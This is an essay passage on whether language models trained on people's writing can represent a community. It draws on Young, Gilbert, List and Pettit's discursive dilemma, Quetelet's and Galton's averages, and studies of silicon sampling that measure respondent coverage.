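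Iris Marion Young's account of what members of a group share may suit models better. Young (2006), in *Representação política, identidade e minorias*, the Portuguese translation of a chapter from 2000, distinguishes interests, opinions and perspectives. Interests concern what people need to reach their goals, and opinions are their principles, values and priorities. A social perspective is the set of experiences, questions and assumptions from which people in a similar social position begin to reason, though they may reach opposite conclusions. The Pittsburgh Courier, a Black weekly, published opinions from the libertarian far right to the socialist far left, but Young recognises an African American perspective in its choice of events to cover and the questions it asked about them.

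On this account, a representative can express a group's perspective without attributing one opinion to everybody in it. A model trained on letters from the cannery estate could be useful at a planning meeting if it produced the questions that recur in the letters, such as why the new signs are in only one script. It wouldn't have to predict what the residents would decide.

But Young wouldn't call this political representation. She sees representation as a relationship over time, in which people authorise a representative and later demand an account. James Fishkin's deliberative polls bring together random samples of citizens to debate policy. Young grants that such sampling may reproduce a society's range of perspectives fairly reliably, as Fishkin claims, but she denies that the participants are political representatives, because they have no active connection to a constituency. A model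 trained on the estate's letters would also lack that connection unless the residents established it.

### Likeness without accountability

Pitkin had raised a similar objection in 1967, that descriptive representation leaves "no room for representation as accountability". It is hard to see how anyone could answer for being typical in the way a politician can answer for a decision.

Mansbridge concedes part of this, accepting that likeness can lull voters into believing that someone is looking after their interests. One Black member of Congress told the political scientist Carol Swain that Black voters' "shameless loyalty to their incumbents" left nobody watching how representatives performed. Mansbridge expects the danger to shrink when several candidates from the same group compete, because voters can then compare them. In *“A Contingent ‘Yes’” Revisited* (2023), she still defends descriptive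 representation. She cites evidence that Black constituents in the United States are more likely to contact Black representatives, and that these representatives are more likely to help Black citizens from outside their districts. But she accepts Katherine Tate's point that Black constituents who feel better represented don't come to trust the wider political system more.

The political scientist Henry Farrell applies Pitkin's objection to the AI industry in Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, which accompanies a paper written with Hahrie Han. Farrell argues that people who discuss AI and democracy focus on choosing a sample that resembles the public and getting its members to deliberate. One example is a call for proposals from OpenAI, which wanted "a broadly representative group of people" to discuss and decide on rules for AI. Its suggested questions included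 whether an AI should by default reflect "the persona of a median individual in the world", but OpenAI didn't commit to following the answers.

Farrell suspects that engineers like this approach because it resembles their own work. Pitkin quotes the French revolutionary politician Mirabeau, who said in 1789 that a representative body is to the nation what a map drawn to scale is to its land. Software engineers are used to making compressed versions of things that, like maps, lose some detail but remain useful. For them, improving democracy can become the technical problem of drawing a better map. But a map only gives information. The public hasn't authorised the members of such a group to decide anything, and the members don't report back to the public. The group has probably dissolved by the time anyone wants to complain about its conclusions, and a company can ignore the conclusions it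 finds inconvenient.

Farrell calls the explanation of why engineers favour sampling highly speculative, but the objection about power doesn't depend on that explanation. A better reply to the objection is that talk can matter more than Pitkin allowed. Mansbridge thinks Pitkin drew too sharp a line between talking and governing, because good deliberation changes what a legislature decides. Some assemblies of ordinary citizens also have a definite task. British Columbia asked one such assembly to assess the province's electoral system and design a new one. But its members had that role because the province assigned it to them, and another group of equally typical citizens would not have had it.

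A silicon sample would make Farrell's problem worse. It might give OpenAI similar information at a lower price, but it would have no participants who could refuse a loaded question or tell a newspaper that the company had ignored their answers.

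## What a community is, and whether it has one identity

The council signed its letter about the ferry "the people of Pellbridge", as though 9,000 residents were one party with one opinion. Whether they are depends on what makes people a group. Philosophers disagree about that, and their answers matter here because a model trained on people's marks can capture some kinds of group much better than others.

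### Left-handers, rowers and peoples

People can share an attribute without having anything to do with one another, as Pellbridge's left-handers do. *Five Faces of Oppression* (Young, 2014) gives eye colour and make of car as other examples. Young calls such a classification an "aggregate", a sense of the word that doesn't involve computing an average or training a model. A model can describe such people well, because a large random sample of left-handers' sheets would show how left-handers write, and there is no further fact about them as a group to capture.

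An association is an organisation that people set up and join, such as a club, a church or a company. Suppose a model learns from the emails of everyone in Pellbridge's rowing club. It could pick up how rowers write and what they complain about. But whether the club has raised its fees depends on what its committee decided under its rules, even if members wrote eighty emails assuming a rise. The minutes would settle the matter, but they record the club's decisions, not any one rower's opinions.

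Young thinks women, Black Americans and Jews are not groups in either of these ways. She defines a social group as people whose practices or way of life set them apart from at least one other group, and who feel an affinity with one another because of it. Most members find that they already belong rather than choosing to join, and others treat them accordingly. The philosopher George Sher had objected that there are as many groups as there are combinations of people, so paying special attention to the visible ones is favouritism. Young replies that Black Americans are a group mainly because of a social status, the history that came with it, and people's identification with both. Skin colour matters less, since some people with fairly light skin identify as Black.

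On this account, a group exists only in relation to other groups. Young's example is an American Indian people who thought of themselves as "the people" until they met others. A model trained only on the cannery estate's sheets would therefore learn the estate's writing habits but not which of them are distinctive. To learn that, it would also need writing from the rest of the town.

Outsiders can also decide who belongs to a community. In Vichy France, the authorities marked many people as Jews who were so assimilated that they had no specifically Jewish identity, and some of them later developed one. A model of their earlier letters could not have detected that group, because it didn't exist yet.

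Young also denies that members of a group share a common nature. Black Americans differ in age, class, region, sexuality and nationality, and any of these can become the identity that matters in a given situation. Essentialising a group means treating its label as if it fixed what its members are like. *Young, Gilbert, and Social Groups*, an article in *Social Theory and Practice*, accuses Young herself of essentialising certain groups and of using arbitrary categories. The complaint has some force, because her list of oppressed groups includes old people, and it isn't obvious that they have a way of life in common.

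### Waiting together and walking together

In *Gender as Seriality*, Young uses Jean-Paul Sartre's idea of a series to explain how women can be a social collective without all having the same identity. A series is a collection of people whom some outside arrangement puts in the same position. Sartre's example is a queue for a bus. The route and the timetable connect the people in it, who needn't identify with one another or share any goal except catching the bus.

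Pellbridge's ferry passengers are a series, connected by the ferry company's timetable. A model trained on their letters might reproduce their complaints about the last sailing very well, but it would reflect the timetable only as far as the letters mention it. If the passengers start meeting to fight the closure, they become more than a series, perhaps within a week, but the model would still represent them as they were when they wrote.

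Margaret Gilbert (1990) asks for a stronger bond. *Walking Together* starts with Sue Jones, who is out walking when Jack Smith begins to walk beside her. Each may want to go on like this, and may even know that the other does too. Gilbert argues that they still aren't going for a walk together, because if Jack drew ahead, Sue would have no right to tell him off. Once he has asked to join her and she has agreed, she has that right, and he is obliged to do something about the gap. Both have expressed their willingness to pursue the goal jointly. Their commitments take effect at the same moment, and neither can cancel the arrangement alone.

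Gilbert calls people with such a joint commitment a plural subject and holds that social groups are plural subjects. In later work, Gilbert acknowledges that some theorists are reluctant to accept joint commitment because it goes beyond what individuals personally intend or believe.

People can commit themselves jointly to an opinion as well as a goal. Suppose Jack remarks on the terrific weather and Sue agrees. When they meet a friend who finds it too hot, Sue can answer, "We think it's great." From then on, they should try to appear to agree about the weather, though Jack seems free to be privately uncomfortable. A model trained on their diaries might correctly report that one of them was too hot, and so misstate their joint opinion. It could also find praise for the sunshine in the diaries of two people who had never spoken and so had no joint opinion. To learn about a joint commitment,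 the model would need a record of the exchange that created it.

### Three residents and three propositions

Some groups are organised well enough to count as agents. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) summarises the philosopher Christian List's conditions for an agent: it has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. A company can meet these conditions with its accounts, its business plan and staff who carry out the plan. List developed this theory of group agents with Philip Pettit. A problem about voting shows why such a group's views can differ from its members'.

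Suppose Ines, Tom and Ruth sit on a committee that advises the council. P is the proposition that Pellbridge needs the ferry, and Q that the council can afford to run it. The pattern of the members' answers comes from *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002).

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | true | true | true |
| Tom | true | false | false |
| Ruth | false | true | false |
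| Majority | true | true | false |

Everyone on the committee is consistent. Ines accepts both parts and therefore the whole, while Tom and Ruth each reject a different part and therefore the whole. But if the committee adopts the majority's answer to every question, it will hold that the town needs the ferry and that the council can afford it, while denying that both are true. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

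The inconsistency arises because different pairs make up the two majorities. Ines and Tom accept P, Ines and Ruth accept Q, and only Ines accepts both. In general, if a share a of members accepts P and a share b accepts Q, the share accepting both can be as low as a + b − 1, which here is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. With more premises, there may be no one who accepts them all. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Two of the three think the danger is serious, two think the device would work, and two think the loss of pay is bearable. But each employee rejects one of these premises, so all three vote against the device.

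Replacing majority voting with some other rule may not help. List and Pettit prove that no rule meeting three conditions can guarantee a set of group judgments that is complete and consistent and includes everything that follows logically from it. The conditions are that the rule works for any combination of consistent individual views (universal domain), gives every member the same weight (anonymity), and treats every proposition alike, so that the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question (systematicity).

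Real groups reach consistent judgments by giving something up. The committee could vote on P and Q separately and accept whatever follows, even though two of its three members reject that conclusion. It could let Tom decide. It could also hope that discussion aligns its members' views. Majority voting gives consistent results if the members can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of members, the results match the views of the person in the middle.

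Another way to prevent contradictions among k propositions is to raise the threshold from a majority to more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. Fewer than one member in k then rejects any proposition that passes, so at least one member accepts all of them. Since that member's views are consistent, the accepted propositions are too. For the committee's three propositions, the threshold is more than two-thirds. Nothing in the table passes, so the committee would be consistent but would have no opinion on any of the three.

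Combining estimates raises the same difficulty as combining votes. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's third figure is the product of the other two. The median estimates of €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers imply a total of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of the total is €2,900 billion. The averages are also inconsistent, since €103,000 times 30 million is €3,090 billion, while the average estimate of the total is about €3,016 billion.

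A language model can reproduce the dilemma even if its training was faultless. Suppose it has learned the committee's answers perfectly, and an operator asks it to answer each question for the committee in a separate conversation, with the temperature close to zero. It gives the most likely answer each time, which is yes to P, yes to Q and no to "P and Q". If the operator asked all three questions together, the answers might be consistent, but they would be the view of someone like Ines, Tom or Ruth.

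The committee's view on "P and Q" therefore depends on more than what its members think about "P and Q". The same three people accept it if they vote on the premises and reject it if they vote on the conclusion. Once there is a procedure, the members' answers determine the result, but the procedure can't be inferred from those answers. List and Pettit point out that people can also disagree about which propositions should serve as premises.

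### Communities that have no view

The obvious reply is that most communities don't have to make decisions as a group. List and Pettit's examples are courts, promotion boards, political parties, churches and other bodies that have to reach decisions and justify them. Pellbridge's left-handers, for example, don't have to decide anything together, so they have no collective judgment that could be inconsistent.

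Gilbert asks whether every American forms a plural subject with every other American, and doubts that the United States is a clear case of a social group at all. She grants that blue-collar workers aren't always a plural subject either. Young would still count working-class people as a social group, because she thinks a group needs affinity and a shared social position but no joint opinion. The two philosophers may partly mean different things by "group".

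The reply limits what the discursive dilemma shows, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a model to state a community's opinion. Perhaps 40% of the adults on the cannery estate want street signs in two scripts, 25% don't, and the rest have never thought about it. If they have never discussed it together, those figures are all there is to report. A model that answers "we want our script on the signs" states a collective view that doesn't exist, and its users couldn't check the answer against a decision, as they could with the committee. The estate might form a view at a single well-attended meeting, but that view would come from the meeting, not the model.

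### Who says "we"

A community with no opinion about signs can still have an identity. Young describes identity partly as a person's own sense of history, affinity and separateness. Sociologists have increasingly studied how it is expressed publicly. According to *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026), a collective identity exists in this public sense when people make statements about a "we" that differs from a "they" and has common interests, and when audiences can recognise it.

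People's inner sense of being a community can differ from public claims about it. Families on an estate may feel strongly that they belong together without ever writing about it. A council may declare in a brochure that "we are a seafaring people" when most of the town's residents work inland. A trained model picks up public claims easily because they are already text. It can learn about the inner sense only from what people express, so those who express it often have more influence on what the model learns.

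Cha and Kim's own study shows how large that advantage can be. They examined Moltbook, a social platform used mainly by AI agents, programs that post and reply with little human direction. They took 1,706 posts from 15 days in April and May 2026 and had a language model look for strong identity claims. A post counted if it spoke of AI agents as a group and also did at least two of the following: said that agents share a situation, contrasted them with others such as humans or AI companies, or stated what agents are owed or threatened by.

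Strong claims about the agents as a group appeared in 11.9% of posts about court rulings and regulation, compared with 3.0% of posts about no particular event. A single author wrote 46% of the strong claims about legal events, so the difference doesn't show that legal news makes agents in general assert themselves as a group. Across all topics, only 26 of the 227 authors in the analysis made any strong claim, and five of them wrote 62% of the total.

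These counts are rough, because a second language model checked 50 of the posts that the first had flagged and confirmed only 19. Moltbook also isn't evidence of how human communities behave, and its authors may have no inner sense of identity to express. The arithmetic is still relevant to human writing. If five residents write most of the letters to Pellbridge's newspaper that begin "we in this town", a model trained on the letters will learn those five people's idea of the town.

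### One row per person

Drawing on anthropology, Schmer-Galunder (2026) makes a more basic criticism in *Culture in the Code*, arguing that AI datasets treat a person as a bounded, autonomous self and a community as a "mere aggregate of such persons". The example is ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled images that was central to the rise of modern computer vision. The researcher Kate Crawford found 2,833 subcategories of "person" in it. The dataset labelled a young man drinking beer "alcoholic". Every label describes a person in isolation, whereas many societies understand people through their relations to others. Schmer-Galunder cites Ubuntu philosophy, which ties rights and responsibilities to the community, and Marcel Mauss's work on how gifts create kinship and status between givers and receivers. The delay before a return gift also matters, because repaying a gift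 immediately would turn it into a purchase.

Pellbridge's library collected its data this way. Each sheet records one person's alphabet, age and district. It doesn't show that a girl on the estate learned the alphabet from her grandmother, or that she writes to cousins abroad. If the volunteer shuffled the sheets, the model would learn much the same thing.

The criticism fits such a table of individuals better than it fits a language model, whose training text includes exchanges between people, such as quarrels and love letters. The library could also have asked who taught whom to write. Schmer-Galunder might answer that a record of kinship isn't kinship, but the same is true of an anthropologist's field notes. ImageNet's insulting labels are a separate fault, because polite labels would isolate people just as much. A dataset that assumed everyone in a society had a communal sense of self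 would also essentialise them.

### Nine peoples across a border

Whoever collects data about a community must also decide who belongs to it, and a fixed label suits some peoples badly. Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Knowing Is Not Telling*, tested how language models describe nine peoples who live on both sides of China's south-western border. In a project that began in the 1950s, the Chinese state sorted its population into 56 official categories, called minzu, whose names and boundaries often don't match those used in neighbouring countries. One category, "Dai", covers several groups in China who speak Tai languages. Related peoples are known as Shan in Myanmar and Lao in Laos, while "Thai" usually refers to Thailand.

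The researchers looked for what they call identity ossification, in which a model describes a people that spans several countries as if it belonged to a single nation. For each people they compiled a reference document, the Knowledge Card, covering where its members live, what they call themselves, how they migrated, and which practices and beliefs they share across the border. They wrote eleven open questions, such as "Describe the history of the Dai people" and "Can a person be both Dai and Thai at the same time?", and paired each with a yes-or-no question about the same cross-border tie. They asked the two separately so that the yes-or-no question couldn't influence the open answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 answered in English and in Chinese, which produced 396 open answers.

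Another language model, Claude Sonnet, gave each open answer one to three points on each of four criteria, for a total of 4 to 12. The criteria were whether the answer described ties across the border, allowed for fluid identities, and recognised shared culture, and whether its main subject was the people or a state. DeepSeek's answer in Chinese to a basic question about the Wa got a 4 because it described them at length as a minority in China and never mentioned the Wa State in Myanmar. To check the scoring, nine people, one for each community, also scored 144 of the answers. Their agreement with Claude was 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

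The researchers also read the low-scoring answers and found five recurring patterns:

- presenting the people mainly as a Chinese minority;
- replacing the answer with the language of state policy;
- adding ties abroad as an afterthought;
- reducing identity to official registration;
- denying a tradition that the Knowledge Card documents as shared.

At least one pattern appeared in 32.8% of all answers, 10.1% of GPT-5.1's English answers and 62.6% of DeepSeek's Chinese answers. When asked in Chinese whether someone could identify as both a Chinese Jingpo and Wunpawng, DeepSeek replied that all ethnic groups are equal members of the Chinese national family under the leadership of the Communist Party, but did not answer the question.

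Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause. Open answers averaged 8.50 points when the model got the paired factual question right and 8.35 when it got it wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. In one case, a model correctly answered that the Hani in China and the Akha in Thailand share a culture, but its open answer about that culture denied any cross-border connection. Three other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed no reliable link either, with averages of 8.45 and 8.79. A factual quiz would therefore be a poor test of how a model portrays a people. However, the yes-or-no answers were somewhat unstable, which could hide a modest effect of knowledge. Over three runs, DeepSeek gave the same answer every time to only 71.7% of the Chinese questions.

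The gap between 10.1% and 62.6% reflects a difference in both model and language. All five models gave more single-nation answers to Chinese questions than to English ones, but Sun and colleagues concede that the language itself may not be the cause. All nine peoples have an official Chinese category, and a question in Chinese supplies that category. A single-nation answer also isn't always a mistake. Sun and colleagues describe "Dai" as a Chinese administrative term, so a description of a minority in China arguably answers the question "What are the Dai people?"

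The choice of human scorers raises a harder problem, because any score for how accurately a model portrays "the community" depends in part on whose boundary the scorer uses. Sun and colleagues had planned to accept anyone who either belonged to the community or had training in ethnology, but they required both after finding that members didn't reliably know about the cross-border ties in the questions. That makes sense for checking facts, but it means that the standard for a good portrayal came partly from scholarship, and some members might not recognise themselves in it. A farmer in Yunnan who thinks of the Akha in Thailand as foreigners could find an answer about one people across five countries just as imposed as an answer about one of China's 56 minzu. Young could still count them all as one social group if they share practices and an affinity, while Gilbert would want to know what they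 had ever committed themselves to together.

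## What an average or a distribution keeps and loses

Once someone has decided who belongs to a community, they still have to reduce its members' faces, handwriting or opinions to something others can use. The simplest way is to take a mean, as BIC did with handwritten letters in 2014. The idea that a mean can represent a whole people is much older.

### The average man

Astronomers measure a star's position many times and take the mean of the results, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out. The Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet applied the same reasoning to people in *A Treatise on Man and the Development of His Faculties*, published in French in 1835. According to Jahoda (2015), in *Quetelet and the emergence of the behavioral sciences*, Quetelet attributed the differences between individuals to "accidental causes" that cancel out in large numbers, so that the mean reflects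 a constant cause. Quetelet wrote that the average man is to a nation "what the centre of gravity is in a body".

Quetelet's comparison with astronomy fails because measurements of a star are all estimates of one position, whereas the differences between Belgians were not errors in measuring an average Belgian. His comparison with a centre of gravity is better, perhaps more so than he intended. A ring's centre of gravity lies in the hole, where there is no metal, and an average can similarly fall where there are no members of the group.

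Jahoda notes that Quetelet first thought of the average man as a fiction but later treated him as a genuine type. Quetelet had already moved far toward the later view in the *Treatise*. He argued there that anyone who combined all the average qualities of their time would represent everything "grand, beautiful, and excellent", that any difference from the average proportions would count as deformity or disease, and that anything beyond the observed limits would be a monstrosity.

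Quetelet, who invented the concept of the average man, also saw limits to averages that some of his successors missed. Doctors have to compare a patient's pulse with an average one, but he warned that this can cause serious mistakes. He wanted them to see people while they were healthy and learn what was normal for each of them. In politics, he rejected any system that took "a sort of average between two dominant ideas", because both sides would dislike it. He preferred to look for ideas that people already had in common.

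### Faces on one plate

In *Composite Portraits* (1878), the English scientist Francis Galton, influenced by Quetelet, tried to photograph a type directly. He later coined the word "eugenics" for improving humanity by selective breeding. Galton hung photographs of different people one behind another on two pins, with their eyes aligned, and exposed them in turn on the same plate. If a single portrait needed an exposure of eighty seconds, he gave each of eight portraits ten seconds. Features that most of the faces shared came out dark and sharp, while individual ones nearly vanished. He wrote that the result "represents no man in particular".

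Art and Medicine's *Composite portraiture* reprints an 1888 letter in which Galton insisted that a composite is not a mean, because a mean would have sharp outlines. The designer of the font Avería, for example, averaged the positions of matching points and got a crisp letter. Galton's plate instead averaged the brightness at each spot, and he used the width of the resulting blur to measure how much the faces differed. If the eight portraits were line drawings, the darkness of a spot on the plate would show how many of them had a line there, which a mean outline would not reveal. But the plate would not show which lines came from the same face.

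For his first trials, Galton used photographs of people convicted of murder, manslaughter or violent robbery, obtained through the Director-General of Prisons. The composites were better looking than the originals because the "special villainous irregularities" had disappeared. He concluded that they showed "the man who is liable to fall into crime". This doesn't follow, because Galton himself observed that all composites are better looking than their components. He also had no composite of law-abiding people from similar backgrounds to compare, so only the label connected the face to crime. Photoworks' *Francis Galton Family Composite* makes the broader criticism that his groupings, which included Jewish schoolboys and Royal Engineers as well as criminals, made social categories look like biological ones.

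### No average airman

By 1950, the US Air Force had measured the bodies of more than 4,000 flying personnel. In *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) warned Air Force engineers against designing for the mean. About half the people who use a doorway built to the average height have to stoop. The problem becomes much worse when a design depends on several measurements at once.

Daniels took ten measurements that matter for clothing and counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, a generous range that covers roughly the middle 25 to 30% of the group. Of 4,063 men, 1,055 were of average height. Of those, 302 also had an average chest, and 143 of these also had average sleeve length. After five measurements 28 men remained, after nine two remained, and after ten none did. Daniels then checked 100 measurements of one of the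 last two men, and only 62 were in the middle 40% of the population.

This result is partly what happens when enough fractions are multiplied together. If the ten measurements had been unrelated, Daniels's figures imply that about six men would have been left after five steps, and the chance of finding even one after ten would have been about 1%. In fact, 28 were left after five steps, because tall men tend to have long arms and legs. Even with such correlations, no man was average in all ten ways. Some men would have qualified under a wider definition of "average", and Daniels admits that any definition is arbitrary.

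He advised using the range of a measurement instead. A doorway sized for a man of 6 feet 1 inch lets 95% of the Air Force through upright. The mean height is still true of the airmen, but it isn't the figure a builder needs to size a doorway.

### Are generated images averages?

The artist Hito Steyerl sees Galton's method at work in AI image generators. In a 2023 essay for New Left Review, she calls their output "mean images", which "converge around the average, the median". When she asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for a picture of herself, it produced an unflattering image of a woman of no particular age. She took this as an approximation of how society sees her, "through a filter of average internet garbage".

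Some of the images that Steyerl discusses are literal averages. The makers of a dataset called Racial Faces in the Wild used software to sort photographs from the internet into four racial categories, and the composite for each category is a ghostly face much like the ones Galton produced. But the argument is too strong as an account of how image generators work. A model that has learned a distribution can sample from it instead of drawing the mean, as PenGPT does when it draws the letter J either with a bar or without one.

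Diffusion models do use a mean while generating an image. They usually learn to estimate the clean image behind a noisy one, and the estimate with the smallest squared error is the mean of all the images that could lie behind the noise. At the start, when almost everything is noise, this estimate is a blur. But the program removes only some of the noise before estimating again, and fewer images remain possible at each step. It usually ends with one sharp picture, and different starting noise leads to a different picture.

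Steyerl's own examples are also hard to explain as averages. She observes that generated bodies drift towards "extreme and unattainable outliers", such as anorexic figures, but an average of many bodies can't be thinner than all of them. She also describes Dreamfusion, an early tool for making three-dimensional models, which often gave its figures several faces pointing in different directions. A face on every side looks more like the result of choosing the likeliest view each time than of averaging the front and back of a head, which would produce a smear. Her pun that these images replace "likenesses with likelinesses" is therefore more accurate than the term "mean images".

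Her question "Whose mean?" still applies after this correction, because even a model that samples perfectly samples from whatever data its makers collected. A user who asks for one picture also sees only one draw, and would need many to see how varied the group is. Even then, the draws could match the group on each question taken separately and still misrepresent the people in it.

### Half yes, half no

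Suppose Pellbridge's council asks residents three yes-or-no questions. Half answer yes to all three, and the other half answer no to all three. An answer profile is one person's complete set of answers, so this town has only two, yes-yes-yes and no-no-no.

If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the mean profile is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and no resident has it. A program could instead generate respondents by sampling. A question's marginal distribution is how often each answer occurs, ignoring how the same people answered the other questions. In Pellbridge, all three marginal distributions are 50% yes and 50% no, so a program that tosses a fair coin for every answer matches all three exactly.

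But the coin tosses produce eight profiles, each with probability ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8. Only two of the eight occur in Pellbridge, so 75% of the generated respondents match no resident. With M questions, the share is 1 − 2/2ᴹ, which is 99.8% for ten questions. The program has lost the joint distribution, which records how often each combination of answers occurs.

People who use silicon samples often make this mistake. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) point out in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* that most earlier studies asked the language model each question separately. Among synthetic respondents with the same attributes, this pairs the answers at random, just as the coin does.

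### Four tests of a silicon sample

The case for simulating survey participants goes back to a 2023 study by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who coined the term "silicon sampling". Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* that Argyle's team gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, the backgrounds of participants in a US election survey and found that it could reproduce the survey's distributions of opinion. In the team's hardest test, the model received eleven of a person's answers and supplied the twelfth. Even there, the team compared distributions and stated that it hadn't evaluated whether the model's answers matched those of each individual.

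Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested simulations of individuals in work that first appeared in 2024. They interviewed Americans for two hours each, gave the interviews to language-model agents, and had each agent answer the General Social Survey as the person interviewed. The agents reached a normalised accuracy of 85%, measured relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. For example, if someone gives the same answer 80% of the time when asked again, an agent that matches 68% of their answers scores 85%. This is probably the best evidence that a model can simulate particular people, but it required a long interview with each person.

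This kind of test measures individual accuracy, the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer as the real person. Ku and colleagues ran a cheaper version with a 2024 election survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan. The models received a respondent's demographic details, their answers to 28 questions and the overall frequencies of the answers, then predicted that person's answers to 14 other questions. The best of three models was right 52.1% of the time. A random forest, a conventional statistical method that learned from about 960 other respondents, reached 58.3%. Always giving the most common answer scored 46.6%, and a method that used only demographic details scored 47.0%. That last figure suggests that details such as age and education reveal very little about these opinions, which is a problem for short persona prompts.

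Scoring a model by accuracy also favours uniform predictions. If 70% of a group favour something and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, a model that answers yes for everybody is right 70% of the time. A model that answers yes for a random 70% is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, although only this model represents the minority at all. Ku and colleagues therefore also compared the spread of the predictions with the spread of the real answers. The predictions had 0.84 times the real spread for the best model and 0.72 times for the random forest, so language models aren't the only models that narrow the spread.

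Marginal fidelity is how closely simulated answer frequencies match real ones on each question. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared these frequencies on 1,498 questions from US opinion polls. This test has the opposite weakness because it doesn't compare individuals, so the coin-tossing program for Pellbridge passes it perfectly.

Correlational fidelity concerns which answers go together. In Pellbridge, anyone's answer to one question predicts their answers to the other two, while the program's coin tosses are unrelated to one another, so a check on individual respondents would catch the program. But a score published by Tristan Williams and colleagues (2026) measures how the average answers of demographic groups vary together from group to group. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that shuffling the answers to each question among a group's members doesn't change this score. On one survey,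 a generator that sampled every answer independently scored 0.994 out of 1, while two random halves of the human data scored 0.995 against each other.

Checking every pair of answers within individuals would be stricter, but it can also fail. Suppose everyone in a town answers yes to either none or two of the three questions, and the four possible profiles are equally common. Each question then has a 50% yes rate and every pair of answers is uncorrelated, so generating each answer by coin toss would match all the marginals and pairwise correlations. Half of the generated respondents would still have a profile that no resident has. The example is contrived, but no one could detect the error from the pairwise figures.

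Kumagae and Kaneko therefore compare whole profiles. Their test, respondent coverage, checks whether every kind of real respondent has a close counterpart in the silicon sample.

### The respondent coverage gap

The test uses the distance between two profiles, which is the average of their distances on all the questions that both respondents answered. For a question with unordered options, the distance is 0 if the answers are the same and 1 if they differ. For a scale, it is the difference between the answers divided by the range of the scale. If two people agree on eight questions, choose different options on a ninth and are three points apart on a tenth, which uses a scale from 1 to 10, their distance is (1 + 3/9)/10, or about 0.13.

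Let H be a set of human respondents and G an equally large set of generated ones. For each human, Kumagae and Kaneko find the distance to the nearest member of G. They then take the 95th percentile of these distances, d⁹⁵(H→G), which shows how far away the sample is from the people it covers worst, apart from the most extreme 5%. They divide it by the same quantity among the humans themselves, where each person's nearest neighbour is another human:

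RCG = d⁹⁵(H→G) / d⁹⁵(H→H)

This ratio is the respondent coverage gap (RCG). A value of 1 means that the silicon sample comes as close to the real respondents as another sample of humans would. A value of 1.27 means that the worst-covered people are 27% farther from their nearest counterpart than they would be with another human sample. A companion measure, the off-support ratio, replaces the numerator with d⁹⁵(G→H) to check whether generated respondents are unlike any human.

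Kumagae and Kaneko took 100 questions from each of two surveys of people in the United States, the World Values Survey (WVS), with 2,594 respondents, and the 2024 American National Election Studies (ANES), with 5,453. They formed 1,333 groups of at least 100 people who shared up to eight attributes, such as women in their thirties. Six language models each simulated 100 respondents for every group. The models answered one question at a time, with up to three of the same simulated respondent's earlier answers in the prompt. This took 13.33 million queries per model.

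For comparison, they built three simple statistical generators from the real answers. The first, Marginals, samples every answer independently, like the coin. The second, Copula, also accounts for how strongly each pair of questions is related. The third, a latent class model, assigns a respondent to one of two types, then samples answers at the rates typical of that type, so it would reproduce the divided Pellbridge exactly.

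| Generator | RCG, WVS | RCG, ANES | Off-support, WVS | Off-support, ANES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.001 | 1.000 | 1.001 | 1.002 |
| Copula | 1.041 | 1.091 | 0.946 | 0.976 |
| Latent class model | 1.105 | 1.143 | 0.959 | 0.950 |
| Marginals | 1.158 | 1.250 | 0.989 | 1.078 |
| gemma-4-12B | 1.199 | 1.332 | 0.793 | 0.942 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 1.218 | 1.353 | 0.840 | 0.838 |
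| gpt-oss-20b | 1.269 | 1.346 | 1.013 | 1.144 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 1.272 | 1.370 | 0.994 | 1.173 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.273 | 1.347 | 0.992 | 1.213 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.275 | 1.277 | 0.722 | 0.853 |

All six language models covered the human respondents worse than independent sampling did. The comparison is a little unfair because the statistical generators had access to the people in the test. When Kumagae and Kaneko built the generators from other members of the same groups, the ranking stayed almost the same, although Llama and Marginals nearly tied on ANES.

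The respondents simulated by Gemma, Gemini and Llama closely resembled some humans, with off-support ratios below 1, but they left other humans out. On ANES, GPT-5.4-nano, gpt-oss and Qwen produced simulated respondents unlike any real one. The choice of the 95th percentile also matters, because at the median Gemma, Gemini and Llama beat Marginals in five of six comparisons. These three models did reasonably well for people with typical views and badly for people with unusual combinations of views, which is an important weakness in anything that claims to represent a whole community.

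The paper's title is slightly misleading, because the models didn't match the answers either. On WVS, their average distance from the real marginals was 0.31 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 for Marginals. The title fits the calibrated versions better. Kumagae and Kaneko changed just enough of each model's answers to give every question the right frequencies, and the RCG fell to 1.126–1.150 on WVS and 1.178–1.232 on ANES. That is better than Marginals, so the models do capture something about which answers belong together. But it is still worse than Copula and the latent class model, and the correction requires already having the human answers.

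Several other settings helped in tests on a smaller set of groups, where Marginals scored 1.161 on WVS and 1.266 on ANES:

- Showing the model all of a respondent's earlier answers, instead of up to three, lowered the RCG for every model on both surveys. Gemma fell to 1.113 on WVS and Llama to 1.156 on ANES, both clearly below Marginals.
- Letting GPT-5.4-nano reason before answering lowered its RCG on ANES from 1.390 to 1.280 at the lowest effort and 1.253 at the highest.
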